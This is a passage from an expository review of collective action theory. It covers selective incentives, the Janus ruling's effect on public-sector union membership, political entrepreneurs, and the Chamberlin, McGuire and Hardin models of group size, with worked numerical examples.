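Rewards therefore suit actions that need only a few people, such as preparing a lawsuit, while punishments suit actions that need nearly everyone, such as a strike. Oliver adds that rewards push organizers towards smaller, more elite actions, because each extra contributor increases the total cost of the rewards. The exception is a reward with jointness of supply, such as a clubhouse that costs the same however many contributors use it.

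Threatening punishment takes few resources when everyone obeys, but members may stop believing a threat that nobody carries out. Some then stop contributing and punishment has to resume, so Oliver expects its use to be uneven and cyclical. Punishment can also cause enough resentment to destroy the cooperation it was meant to protect.

Olson's account of strikes fits her analysis well. He reports that violence was greatest when a union first tried to organize a firm and had many workers to deter. After the union won, workers got used to respecting picket lines and the violence subsided. The farm cooperatives he describes, by contrast, avoid the rising cost of rewards because members pay for what they receive. When an association sells its members a $20 guide for $35, each new member adds to its funds.

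### Who pays for the incentives?

Somebody has to print the guide or hire the pickets before anyone has a reason to contribute. In her 1993 review, Oliver calls this a flaw in Olson's logic. If a selective incentive gets the good supplied, everyone who wants the good benefits, including people who did nothing to provide the incentive. Paying for the incentive is therefore another collective action, with the same temptation to free ride. If rational people never acted collectively, they would never create selective incentives either.

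The objection shows that selective incentives cannot solve the problem from scratch, but Olson's cases contain several ways around it. A small group can act first, as the early local unions did. An outsider can pay, as the government did for the Farm Bureau. An incentive that covers its own costs only needs someone to start it, and political entrepreneurs, who organize a group in return for some personal gain, may be willing to. The union-shop ballots suggest another way, since each worker could help impose compulsory dues on everybody just by voting.

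The economist George Stigler raised a different problem in 1974. If an association adds the cost of lobbying to the price of a service, a rival could offer the same service without the extra charge. A publisher with no campaign to fund could sell the owners their guide for $21 instead of $35. The owners would buy from the publisher, and the association would have no money for lobbying.

Olson partly anticipated this in a footnote. He concedes that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would normally have no surplus to spend on a lobby. But he thinks markets with some monopoly power are far more common, and that a lobby can help the business that supports it, for instance by winning it lower taxes. His cases support both points, since no competitor could offer doctors the protection that local colleagues gave them in court, and farm cooperatives enjoyed favourable tax treatment.

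The reply narrows the theory, because an organization that sells a useful service now also needs some advantage that its rivals cannot copy. It should lose members when rivals catch up. That seems to have happened with union insurance, which attracted railway workers when many private companies would not cover them. Olson thinks the insurance became much less useful for recruiting once private insurers multiplied and governments introduced social security.

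Stigler (1974), in *Free Riders and Collective Action*, offered another explanation of why firms join. He thought "cheap rider" a more accurate term than free rider. If a firm gives nothing, the group may get less of the good, or none, so the firm may prefer to give a little. Firms in the same industry also tend to have unequal interests. For example, a maker of cheap cloth that stayed out of a textile lobby might find that the new tariff protected only expensive cloth. Stigler concluded that many firms have substantial reasons of their own to take part. His argument is persuasive for firms with particular interests to defend, but it does little to explain why a thousand owners who all want the same rebate would join.

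### Members' own reasons and outside patrons

If lobbying is only a by-product, politics should have little to do with why people join. The political scientist Terry Moe surveyed members of five economic associations in Minnesota and reported the results in *The Organization of Interests* (1980). Services mattered to members, especially in the business associations. But many members, particularly in the farm groups, also had political reasons for belonging, and many believed their own contributions affected whether the association succeeded.

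Moe argued that such members could be acting rationally on mistaken beliefs. Someone who overestimates the effect of a $15 payment may pay it for the collective good alone. Moe's argument drops Olson's assumption that members know how little their contributions matter, but keeps his assumption that they weigh costs against benefits. The surveys may understate the role of services, because people may prefer to give a public-spirited reason for something they do mainly for the insurance. Even so, the surveys make it hard to believe that services explain nearly all membership.

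In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), Jack Walker, another political scientist, used a survey of several hundred national associations to study where organizations get their money. Many had started with help from outside patrons such as foundations, government agencies, companies and rich individuals. This was especially common among citizen groups, which people can join whatever their occupation. Walker concluded that organizers had often coped with free riding by finding patrons instead of attracting members with selective benefits.

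A patron with a large enough stake resembles the largest member of a privileged group, so Walker's finding fits Olson's first chapter better than his last. Olson also warned that his theory was of little use for philanthropic lobbies, which work on behalf of people other than their supporters. But patrons can sustain a lobby that has few members and gives them no valuable services, so the by-product theory explains only some of the lobbies that represent large groups.

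### Public-sector unions after *Janus*

In 2018 the US Supreme Court created an unusually good opportunity to see what happens when compulsion ends. Until then, government employees in about half the states could refuse to join the union that bargained for them but still had to pay an agency fee towards the cost of bargaining. In *Janus v. AFSCME* the Court ruled these fees unconstitutional, so employees could now keep the benefits of the union contract without paying anything.

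Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that economically rational workers would stop paying, even if they loved their union. Tang (2025) recounts in *On Unions, Resistance, and the Supreme Court* that many commentators expected unions to lose between 15% and 50% of their members or income. Tang, a law professor, had been one of the pessimists.

The losses were smaller. Bagchi (2026), in *The Impact of Ending Mandatory Union Fees*, used payroll records from 400 jurisdictions in 21 states to count the employees who were paying a union. By 2021 the number had fallen by between 8.9% and 13.4%. At least three-quarters of this decline came from agency fees that stopped automatically, so members who chose to leave account for a drop of at most about 2% to 3%. Tang independently estimates that 2% to 3% of members quit. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that opposes compulsory union fees, gives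 a figure of 22.2%, but this is the share of workers under union contracts who decline to be members, including people who had never joined.

An earlier version of Bagchi's study, *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus* (2026), follows 17 state governments and 376 local ones from June 2018 and finds that about three-fifths of the decline came in the first year. Membership had shown no clear downward trend before the ruling, so the ruling is a likely cause. The percentage decline was about twice as large in state governments as in local ones. Olson would expect a larger decline in state governments if their employees belong to larger and less personal groups, but the two levels of government also employ people in different occupations, and occupation clearly mattered. Bagchi found that membership held fairly steady among teachers, police officers and firefighters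 but fell by 13% to 18% among support staff.

The fee payers had already declined to join, and most of their payments stopped once the law no longer required them, as Olson would have predicted. But nearly all the members stayed, even though they could now save their entire dues by resigning. Some may have valued the help with grievances or the insurance that came with membership. Others may have responded to colleagues, since the union named in the case organized more than a million conversations between members and their co-workers within a year. Tang gives these conversations much of the credit. They may have created social pressure within small groups, which Olson's theory allows, or convinced people that the union was worth supporting, which he thought would not be enough. The membership figures do not show which explanation is right.

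Habit may also have delayed the effect. Existing members had to act to leave, while new employees have to act to join, so free riding could spread slowly as staff turn over. *Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (Lizzeri, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, provides some evidence of this. It compared 23 jurisdictions affected by the ruling with 22 states that had banned compulsory fees before 2002. Free riding barely changed for five years, then rose by about three percentage points by 2024–26. That is far from the collapse many people predicted, but it came after the period covered by Bagchi's data.

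## Political entrepreneurs as organizers of large groups

An association can fund its lobbying by selling its members a guide to property law, but someone has to print the first copies before it has any members. Between 1966 and 1971, several writers argued that people will do this kind of work for personal gain. They extended the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of the entrepreneur, a business pioneer who makes or sells private goods, to political entrepreneurs, who supply collective goods. If these writers are right, a large group may get a collective good even though no member would pay for it unprompted. Size could even help, since a larger group gives an entrepreneur more people to collect from. The writers disagreed about what the entrepreneur gains and from whom.

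### Politicians in search of votes

In *Pressure groups and political entrepreneurs*, a largely admiring review of Olson's book, Richard Wagner (1966) complained that Olson gave too little attention to the institutions through which people deal with one another. Elections are one such institution. A politician can win a group's votes by proposing laws that help its members, even if the group has no officers, dues or lobby. Consumers or farm labourers might get favourable laws this way.

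Suppose a candidate promises the thousand property owners their rebate. Voting for her takes almost no effort, so an owner saves little by leaving it to others. She also has more reason to court a thousand owners than ten. In Wagner's version, a group therefore benefits from being large.

Olson replied in an appendix to the 1971 edition of his book. He called Wagner's point "certainly correct" but saw no conflict with his own argument, which explained why some groups organize and others do not. He added that the special-interest laws of modern democracies show how much organization still matters. This reasonably defends his account of organizations but partly concedes Wagner's point about results. Olson's best-known sentence is about whether large groups further their interests, and a group that gets a law it wants without organizing has done so.

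Wagner's mechanism works best when members care enough about an issue to base their votes on it. An owner with $100 at stake may choose a candidate for other reasons, and a politician who knows this has little to gain by promising the rebate.

### Organizers who sell memberships

In *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969), the political scientist Robert Salisbury compared the organizer to someone starting a business. The organizer invests in a set of benefits and offers them to potential members at a price. The organization lasts as long as members find the benefits worth the dues and the organizer earns enough to carry on. It must also compete with rival organizations and contain internal quarrels. In a review of theories of group membership, Paul Sabatier notes that Salisbury gave the organizer a critical role but followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the main motive.

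In Salisbury's account, the organizer prints the first guides and pays the start-up cost as an investment. Members would still buy the guide if the organizer charged $38 instead of $35. At $38, a thousand sales leave $18,000 after printing costs, enough to cover the $15,000 rebate campaign and leave the organizer $3,000.

The organizer could also skip the campaign and keep all $18,000. Members who joined for the guide would have no reason to leave. Selling memberships therefore explains the organization's existence better than its lobbying. Salisbury acknowledged that organizers may spend some of their profit on causes they favour. That explains the lobbying, but it makes the supply of the collective good depend on the organizer's politics.

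Founders seem to matter a great deal. In *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, Nownes and Neeley (1996) studied public interest groups from the founders' side, which they thought earlier research had virtually ignored. They found that founders and their friends did most to get the groups started, and that free riding was a minor obstacle at that stage. Other founders had help from patrons, as Walker found.

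### A leader who keeps the surplus

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Young (1971), in *Political Leadership and Collective Goods*, applied the profit motive to the collective good itself, including defence, law and order, clean air and highways. Their leader collects resources from the people who want the good, pays for it and keeps whatever is left. Let R be everything the leader collects, C the cost of the good, and K the cost of collecting the money and running the organization. The leader's surplus is

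S = R – C – K

and leading is profitable only if S > 0. The leader doesn't have to value the good at all, unlike the member who pays in a privileged group.

The leader may also face competitors. In *Entrepreneurial Politics And Foreign Policy*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1972) assume that a politician maximizes expected profit, which accounts for the chance of failure. They contrast this with Anthony Downs's theory, in which politicians maximize votes. A politician who wants profit might do well by opposing the government without ever winning office.

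A leader may not supply the good even when the surplus is positive, for the same reason that the guide seller might skip the campaign. Suppose the leader could collect R₀ without supplying anything, and that collection costs the same either way. The leader then gains by supplying the good only if it adds more revenue than it costs, or R – R₀ > C. Olson treats taxes as a means of paying for collective goods, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that the goods can also support a profitable system of taxation. For example, a ruler might keep order because people would otherwise resist his taxes or support a rival.

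When the leader relies on donations, each member's decision depends on what he expects the others to give. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1970) analysed this choice in *I Get By With a Little Help From My Friends*. A donation is wasted if the total falls short and unnecessary if others give enough without it. A leader can influence these expectations by setting a target and telling members how much others have promised.

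Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that rationality and self-interest do not by themselves make free riding worse in larger groups. They expected size to matter mainly when it changed the cost of the good or made communication harder. They criticized the economist James Buchanan for comparing ten people who each valued a $5,000 good at $1,000 with a larger group whose members each valued it much less. They argued that a fair comparison would be between ten people and a thousand people who each valued it at $1,000.

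They were right that Buchanan had changed two things at once. But a member also considers the chance that his own donation will decide the outcome. Even if the value of the good stays constant, that chance usually falls as the group grows, because more people could make up the missing amount.

### Olson's reply

Olson thought the new writings contained errors, but he accepted that they also contained something useful. He argued that an entrepreneur does different work in a small group than in a large one.

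Members of a small group have a reason to bargain with one another, but also reasons to hold out for better terms. Someone who threatens never to take part may have to carry out the threat to remain believable. While they bargain, everyone loses the benefits of the good, and by the time they agree, circumstances may have changed enough to restart the bargaining. An entrepreneur whom members trust or fear, or who can tell when they are bluffing, may help them reach a better arrangement. Even one who only saves them time can leave everyone better off and take a share of the gain. Olson expected many such entrepreneurs to come forward, because there is something to gain and some people like to lead, but he did not think they were certain to succeed.

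He argued that an entrepreneur in a latent group normally cannot obtain any of the good through voluntary cost-sharing. For example, suppose a leader offers to run the rebate campaign for a total of $17,000, when the campaign costs $15,000 and collecting the money costs $500.

| | 10 equal owners | 1,000 equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| Price per owner | $1,700 | $17 |
| Rebate per owner | $10,000 | $100 |
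| Leader's surplus if everyone pays | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Leader's surplus if one owner refuses | –$200 | $1,483 |
| Refusals before the leader makes a loss | 0 | 88 |

With ten owners, the leader can credibly threaten to cancel the campaign if anyone refuses. An owner who refuses saves $1,700 but risks losing $10,000. He might still gamble that the leader will ask the other nine for about $1,722 each, enough to cover the costs, so the leader has to persuade him that this won't happen.

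With a thousand owners, the leader would still profit after 88 refusals. An owner's $17 determines whether the campaign is profitable only if exactly 88 others refuse, and he has little reason to expect that. The example favours the large group, since collecting from a thousand people would probably cost more than collecting from ten.

Olson therefore called the successful leader of a large group "above all an innovator with selective incentives". The possible gains from organizing a large group are often enormous, so he expected many people to try and many to fail. Leaders of large groups may also have to bargain, because these groups often contain smaller ones and join wider coalitions. He concluded that the idea of the entrepreneur enriched his theory without contradicting it. His argument is a good answer to anyone who expects leaders to finance large groups through donations, but a weaker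 one to Wagner, whose politician needs votes rather than money.

### Who pays the leader?

Oliver objected that providing selective incentives is itself a collective action. The political theorist Michael Taylor makes a similar objection to political entrepreneurs. A leader's work benefits the whole group, so members are tempted to let others support the leader. For instance, if the owners need a particular candidate to win, each can leave the campaigning to the rest. Taylor argues that a leader who attracts support with private rewards is using selective incentives, the solution Olson had already proposed.

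A church or a political party can send an organizer to a village that could not afford one. This explains how the village gets its organizer, but not how the church or party overcame its own free-rider problem.

The objection fails when the leader's pay comes from private exchanges. An organizer who sells guides earns a living without asking anyone to sacrifice for the group, because nobody can get a guide by waiting for others to buy one. The objection is much stronger against a leader who lives on donations or needs volunteers to punish people who don't pay.

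Taylor also thinks leaders do more than hand out incentives. Many people will contribute only if others do, and a leader can keep track of who is contributing and tell everyone else. Samuel Popkin's *The Rational Peasant* (1979) describes how the Catholic Church, the Cao Dai and Hoa Hao religious movements, and the Communist Party gained support in Vietnam. Their organizers helped villages with problems such as irrigation, insurance and settling disputes. Each movement could build a large following out of many small successes. This resembles Olson's federal group, except that the organizers came from outside.

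Laboratory experiments suggest that how hard it is to create an authority depends on who the members are. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) separated cooperative from uncooperative people based on their behavior in a game about contributing to a common good. When the researchers imposed rules backed by heavy punishments, both kinds of group generally made high contributions. When the groups had to develop their rules by voting, the uncooperative ones failed to reach high levels of cooperation. This strongly supports Taylor's objection, because the people who most needed an authority did not create an adequate one.

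In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to someone else. Groups that could transfer this power sustained cooperation, while groups in which everyone kept their own could not overcome free riding. Cooperative players who did not want to punish anyone gave their power to players who did. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that players tacitly left punishment to the strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing. Neither result required members to pay a leader, so some groups can overcome the second free-rider problem without the solution the profit theory suggests.

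### Leaders in Uganda and Myanmar

In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) tested central authority among people who already worked together. They recruited 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives to play a game in which each farmer could keep money or contribute it to a common pot. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* explains that researchers usually double the pot in such games and share it among all the players, which gives each player a reason to free ride.

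In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) report an experiment with 1,541 farmers from 50 communities, in which monitors had the power to punish players. Some groups elected their monitor, while others had one chosen by lottery. Having a central authority raised contributions, and groups that elected their monitor gave more than groups whose monitor was chosen by lottery. The experiment is good evidence that an authority can help once a group has one. It doesn't test whether hope of profit would produce such an authority, because the researchers created the position and gave it its powers.

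Profit may even make a leader less effective. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that people's response to punishment depends on the punisher's perceived motives, and that people often disapprove when the punisher might benefit. They discuss an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee. Keeping the surplus gives a leader a stronger reason to collect contributions, but it also gives members a reason to doubt the leader's motives.

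In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of union leaders outside the laboratory, working with a national union confederation in Myanmar as it prepared for minimum-wage negotiations. They studied workers from 17 garment factories and the "line leaders" who recruit members and carry messages between workers and union officers. The researchers put line leaders into randomly chosen discussion groups of five or six without announcing who they were. Workers in groups with a leader ended up preferring wages 22% closer to the union's preferred level than workers in groups without one. The leaders did not bring workers closer to the view of the typical worker in the group, so they were winning support for the union's position more than finding a compromise.

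In a second experiment, the researchers asked workers to give up the rest of their only day off to complete a survey that would help the union's case. They promised the union's training centre an extra donation for every discussion group whose members all attended. An invitation from a leader did not by itself increase attendance. But attendance was 36% higher when workers heard that a leader would invite all but one of their group than when they heard that the leader would invite only one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer would expect this result if leaders work by changing members' beliefs about what others will do. Boudreau and colleagues advise caution because the pandemic cut their sample from a planned 28 factories. The groups were also small, and a single absence would cost the training centre the extra donation, so these workers were more like the ten property owners than the thousand.

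The same study suggests that private gain is not the main reason people lead. The union did not pay its line leaders or factory presidents, and 41% of the line leaders and 71% of the presidents said they had suffered at work for their union activity. When the researchers gave people 1,500 kyat to keep or share with an orphanage, ordinary workers gave about 1,269 kyat on average and line leaders gave about 142 more. Few leaders can have taken the role for the money, though some may have enjoyed it or hoped for a later career in the union.

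## Chamberlin and McGuire: larger groups can supply more of a nonrival good

Two papers argued that a group may supply more of a collective good as it grows, even without a leader or selective incentives. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, distinguished Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the best amount from his claim that they supply less in absolute terms. He did not dispute the first claim, but used Olson's framework to show that the second is not generally true. McGuire (1974), in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*, reached a similar result for perfectly nonrival goods.

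### Cournot behaviour and reaction curves

Chamberlin and McGuire both assume Cournot behaviour, which means that each member treats the others' contributions as fixed and chooses the contribution that suits him best. Cournot made the same assumption about firms choosing how much to produce. In Chamberlin's account, members repeatedly adjust their contributions after seeing what the others gave, each time wrongly assuming that the others won't adjust theirs in response. This continues until nobody wants to change his contribution, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

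Chamberlin used this assumption to make Olson's latent group more precise. Olson had said that members of such a group do not notice one another's contributions, which could mean that they lack information. In Chamberlin's version, members know exactly what everyone has given and how much of the good it buys, but they expect nobody to respond to what they do.

A reaction curve shows how much one member gives for each amount the others give. If he cuts his gift by a dollar whenever the others give a dollar more, the curve has a slope of –1 and the total stays the same. If he cuts it by less than a dollar, the total rises. Chamberlin pointed out that *The Logic of Collective Action* considers only the slope of –1, although Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for other slopes a year after the book was published.

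Chamberlin expects a smaller cut because of the income effect, which Olson and Zeckhauser had used to explain why a protected ally may still spend something on defence. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, express it through "full income", a member's own money plus whatever the others give. Suppose a resident has $100 and his neighbours put $30 into a fund for a park. His full income is now $130, although he cannot spend the neighbours' $30 on himself. If the park and his private purchases are both normal goods, which people want more of as they get richer, he will want to spend part of the extra $30 on each. He can increase his private spending only by giving less to the park, so he cuts his gift, but by less than $30.

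The income effect works differently for other kinds of goods. People want less of an inferior good as they get richer, so a dollar from the neighbours can lead a resident to cut his gift by more than a dollar. At the other extreme, residents might not cut their gifts at all, so that supply would grow in direct proportion to the group's size, or they might even increase their gifts until the group had spent everything on the good. Chamberlin thought such behaviour highly unlikely and left it out of his analysis.

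### What happens when a second member arrives

Suppose each member has $100, a unit of the collective good costs $1, and a member's utility is

U = 0.5 ln(y) + 0.5 ln(Q)

where y is the member's private spending and Q is the total amount of the good. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar of either adds less than the one before. Because the two weights are equal, a member wants to divide his full income equally between private spending and the good. If the others give a total of G, he wants the group to have (100 + G)/2 units, so his own gift is

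g = (100 + G)/2 – G = 50 – G/2

He therefore cuts his gift by 50 cents for every dollar the others give.

A member on his own gives $50. A newcomer who sees this wants 75 units in total and gives $25. The first member then cuts his gift to $37.50, which leads the newcomer to raise hers to $31.25. The changes get smaller until both give $33.33. The first member gives $16.67 less than he did alone, but the newcomer gives $33.33, so the total rises from $50 to $66.67.

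With n equal members, each gives 100/(n + 1), for a total of 100n/(n + 1). The group as a whole would do best by spending half of its money on the good, which is 50n.

| Members | Gift per member | Total supplied | Best amount | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 500 | 409.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 5,000 | 4,901.0 |

Olson is still right that members of larger groups give less and that the shortfall grows very quickly, but the total does not fall, and no group goes without the good. Someone in the group of ten has 90.9 units of the good and $90.90 to spend privately, while someone alone has 50 units and $50. The larger group therefore serves its members' interests better if we judge by what they receive, but much worse if we compare its supply with the 500 units it could have had.

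### When members have to divide the good

Now suppose the good is rival and the members divide it equally. Each receives Q/n, so a member's utility becomes

U = 0.5 ln(y) + 0.5 ln(Q) – 0.5 ln(n)

The last term depends only on group size, which a member's gift does not affect. Everyone therefore gives the same as before but enjoys much less of the good.

| Members | Total supplied | Amount each enjoys if nonrival | Amount each enjoys if divided |
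|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 9.1 |

Chamberlin calls this loss the congestion effect. He concludes that the level of collective benefits rises with group size when the good is what Olson calls inclusive, and falls when it is exclusive, meaning that members have to divide it.

Total spending stays the same in this example only because the logarithms make two effects of sharing cancel exactly. A member gets less from each dollar he gives, but he also has less of the good and so wants more of it. In Olson's model, with the group benefit fixed at 100T, only the first effect operated, so the total fell as members joined.

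Crowding can also reduce a good's value to each member without dividing the good completely among them. If a second member's use lowered that value by less than a quarter, both would still enjoy more than one member would alone, because 75% of 66.7 is 50. With ten members, the good could lose up to 45% of its value before each enjoyed less than a lone member would. This tolerable loss always stays below 50%, because the total never reaches 100. If crowding keeps getting worse as people join, it will eventually outweigh the income effect, so a good that is inclusive for the first few members may not stay inclusive.

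Oliver and Marwell give an example of how rivalry discourages contributors. Suppose a university lets a researcher buy a $500 computer terminal only if everyone in her department can use it. In a department of ten, she gets a tenth of its time, so she will buy it only if having a terminal to herself would be worth more than $5,000. In a department of a hundred, it would have to be worth more than $50,000.

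They argue that Olson's claim about size is clearly correct only when a good's cost rises at least in proportion to the number of people who share it. They think few collective goods are like this, because most rival goods are easy to keep from people who don't pay, and they had to invent the university's rule to make their example work. This underestimates how common such goods are, since fish in the open sea, for example, are rival and hard to keep from other boats.

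Their argument is more convincing for political action. Contributors care about the costs they pay themselves. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean it up does not. Similarly, a tax loophole may take the same amount of lobbying whether it benefits one company or a thousand, even though it costs taxpayers far more in the second case. Many of the lobbies in Olson's book sought benefits of this kind.

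### McGuire's ceiling

In the example, the total approaches 100 as the group grows but never reaches it. McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing And the Equilibrium Provision of Public Goods*, explain this limit with what they call the free-rider-inducing supply, the smallest amount from others that makes a person stop giving. Here it is 100, because a member gives 50 – G/2 when the others give G, and so gives nothing when G is 100. Below 100, every member still gives a little. As the number of equal members increases, each gift shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 100.

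The ceiling on a group's total spending can be very close to what one person would spend alone. Suppose each member has an income of 100 and puts a weight of *a* on the collective good and 1 – *a* on private spending. A lone member then spends 100*a* on the good, while even an enormous group spends less than 100*a*/(1 – *a*) in total.

| Share of income a lone member spends on the good | Total with 1 member | Total with 10 members | Ceiling |
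|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 90.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.99 | 11.11 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.009 | 1.010 |

Few people would spend half their income on a park or a lobby. If they would spend 1%, making the group a thousand times larger raises the total supplied by about 1%. The income effect therefore refutes the claim that the total must fall, but it gives large groups little advantage in most practical cases.

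McGuire and Shrestha's reasoning also applies to money from outside the group. Suppose a foundation buys 30 units of the good. A lone member cuts his gift by $15, so half of the foundation's money adds to the supply. Ten members together cut theirs by $27.30, and a hundred cut theirs by $29.70. In a very large group, members who are already giving cut their total gifts by almost as much as the outsider gives. The patrons Walker studied could accomplish more because they often helped start groups, and the example leaves out the cost of starting one.

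### Members with different incomes

A newcomer does not always raise the total. In the example, a member's free-rider-inducing supply equals his income. Someone with $60 who joins the group of ten gives nothing, because the group already supplies 90.9 units. Someone with $200 would buy 100 units alone, which is just enough to make all ten original members stop giving. The total rises from 90.9 to 100, but the newcomer pays for all of it, which is what Olson described as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

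Income differences do not always increase supply, however. Cornes and Hartley show that moving income from one contributor to another does not change the total as long as both keep giving. For example, two members with $100 each supply 66.7 units together. If their incomes become $130 and $70, the richer one gives $63.33 and the poorer one $3.33, so the total is still 66.7 units. If their incomes become $150 and $50, the poorer member stops giving and the richer one buys 75 units, raising the total.

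Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, extended McGuire's model to members with different preferences. He found that, under a reasonable assumption about those preferences, the total supply of the good still rises when the group grows in the way he specifies. Contributions do not always settle down as members respond to one another, and he also worked out when they do. If ten members with $100 each start with none of the good and all act at once, each gives $50. Each then sees that the others gave $450 and gives nothing, so in the next round they all give $50 again. If they take turns instead, they settle at about $9.10 each.

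### Goods without an income effect

The total stays the same if members want the same amount of the good however rich they are. Olson considered this case in 1965, and his equations show what happens when the good is nonrival. Suppose T units still cost T², but each unit is now worth 100 to every member, so a newcomer adds to the group's benefit without reducing any other member's.

| Members | Amount supplied if members divide a fixed benefit | Best amount | Amount supplied if every member gets the full benefit | Best amount |
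|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 500 |

When every member gets the full benefit, each wants the group to have 50 units regardless of its size, because the next unit would cost more than the 100 it is worth to him. Companies lobbying for higher profits may be close to this case, since a company that becomes richer does not necessarily gain more from a tariff. The nonrival nature of the good keeps the total in this table from falling, and the income effect matters only for whether it rises.

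### Start-up costs and the cost of taking part

Both of Chamberlin's effects concern goods that people can buy a little at a time. His analysis leaves out start-up costs, which Olson considered an important obstacle to collective action. If the good in the example required $200 before anyone could have any, no member could pay that alone, and ten members acting separately would get nothing. Chamberlin replied that this failure does not depend on group size. He is right if the good is nonrival and the members are equal, because adding people changes neither the start-up cost nor what any one member can pay.

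With a small cost of taking part, groups still supply the good, but large groups no longer have any advantage over a group of ten. Suppose that giving anything costs a member $1 in time and postage. In a group of ten or more, between five and ten members will contribute, and the group will have between 82.5 and 90 units, even if it has a thousand members.

The cost of taking part is much more damaging when the good is rival, because a member's share of what he buys shrinks as the group grows, while the cost of taking part does not. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, added small participation costs to a model in which larger groups had supplied more of even rival goods. They found that if the good is rival enough, large groups fail to supply it, as Olson had said.

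Chamberlin's model also has no organization costs, which Olson thought rose with the number of members, because its members never communicate or bargain. But the model requires everyone to know how much the others have given, which is easy for two neighbours and much harder for a thousand strangers.

### Small groups that bargain

Chamberlin's result assumes that members act independently in both small and large groups, which may favour the larger group. Two members who could make a binding agreement would each give $50 and have 100 units, more than any number of equal members acting separately could supply. Three members who bargained successfully would have 150. If small groups can bargain and large ones cannot, as Olson later argued, the total may fall with size even when the good is nonrival and normal.

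It also assumes that a growing population leaves everything else unchanged. In *Monopolistic Competition, Growth and Public Good Provision*, Pecorino (2009) built a model in which a larger population has more kinds of private goods to buy. Money then becomes more useful to each person, so giving it away is a greater sacrifice, and the total supply of the collective good falls.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, found that laboratory groups of 40 and 100 supplied a nonrival good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. This goes against Olson and Chamberlin, who both expected larger groups to fall further short of the efficient level. It does not confirm the income effect, though, because in the standard version of this experiment a selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever the size of the group. The players who gave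 must have had some other motive or misunderstood the game.

### Do large groups want more expensive goods?

Olson had another defence of the claim that large groups fail. In a footnote, he called it a "surely reasonable" empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's share of the benefit. The army a nation wants, for example, costs more than the street lamp a few neighbours want. Large groups would then fail more often even if adding members to a particular group did no harm.

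Chamberlin also thought that small and large groups might want different kinds of goods, so that a small group might supply enough for its purpose while a large group did not. He considered this worth studying but said nobody had any evidence for it. If it is true, a comparison of existing groups could show large ones failing more often even though size was not the cause.

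## Hardin, Oliver and Marwell on why a few members can supply a large group

In Chamberlin's model, every member of a large group gives a little. Russell Hardin, Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell were more interested in members who give a lot. If a few people want a nonrival good enough to provide it themselves, thousands of others can use it without anyone having to contribute more. Olson knew this could happen when one member had a very large stake. Hardin, Oliver and Marwell argued that it happens often, and Oliver and Marwell added that it may become easier as the group grows.

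### The smallest subgroup that gains by paying

Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, showed that members of Olson's latent and intermediate groups face the same game, in which each member does better by keeping his money. He therefore thought the two kinds of group "are not logically different", although one may cooperate more often than the other, and he used prisoner's dilemma experiments to suggest why. He also proved that, in his model, the outcome in which everyone pays would beat any other realizable outcome in a vote. This fits the ballots in which workers chose compulsory union membership.

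In *Collective Action* (1982), Hardin shifted attention from the size of the group, n, to another number, k. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, k is the size of a subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" without help from anyone else. To find the smallest such subgroup, list the members in order of what the good is worth to them, starting with the largest, and add up their benefits until the sum exceeds the cost:

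V₁ + V₂ + … + V_k > C

These k members can split the bill in proportion to their benefits and all come out ahead.

Hardin then redefined Olson's types of group. A group is privileged if k is 1, which agrees with Olson. It is latent if k is more than 1, because the members of the subgroup then face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. It is intermediate if k is only slightly more than 1. Olson had separated latent from intermediate groups by whether members notice one another's contributions. Hardin's definitions use neither this criterion nor n.

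The example of the property owners and their $15,000 campaign shows whether k depends on n. At first, ten owners each have $1 million of property and stand to gain $10,000. The group can grow because more people divide the same $10 million of property, or because each newcomer brings another $1 million.

| Owners | k if they divide the same property | k if each brings $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
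| 100 | 16 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 151 | 2 |

If newcomers bring their own property and the campaign still costs $15,000, two owners can pay for it and profit, however many others benefit. Hardin was therefore right that k need not depend on group size. But k rises almost in proportion to n when members have to divide a fixed benefit, so Olson's argument still holds for goods of that kind.

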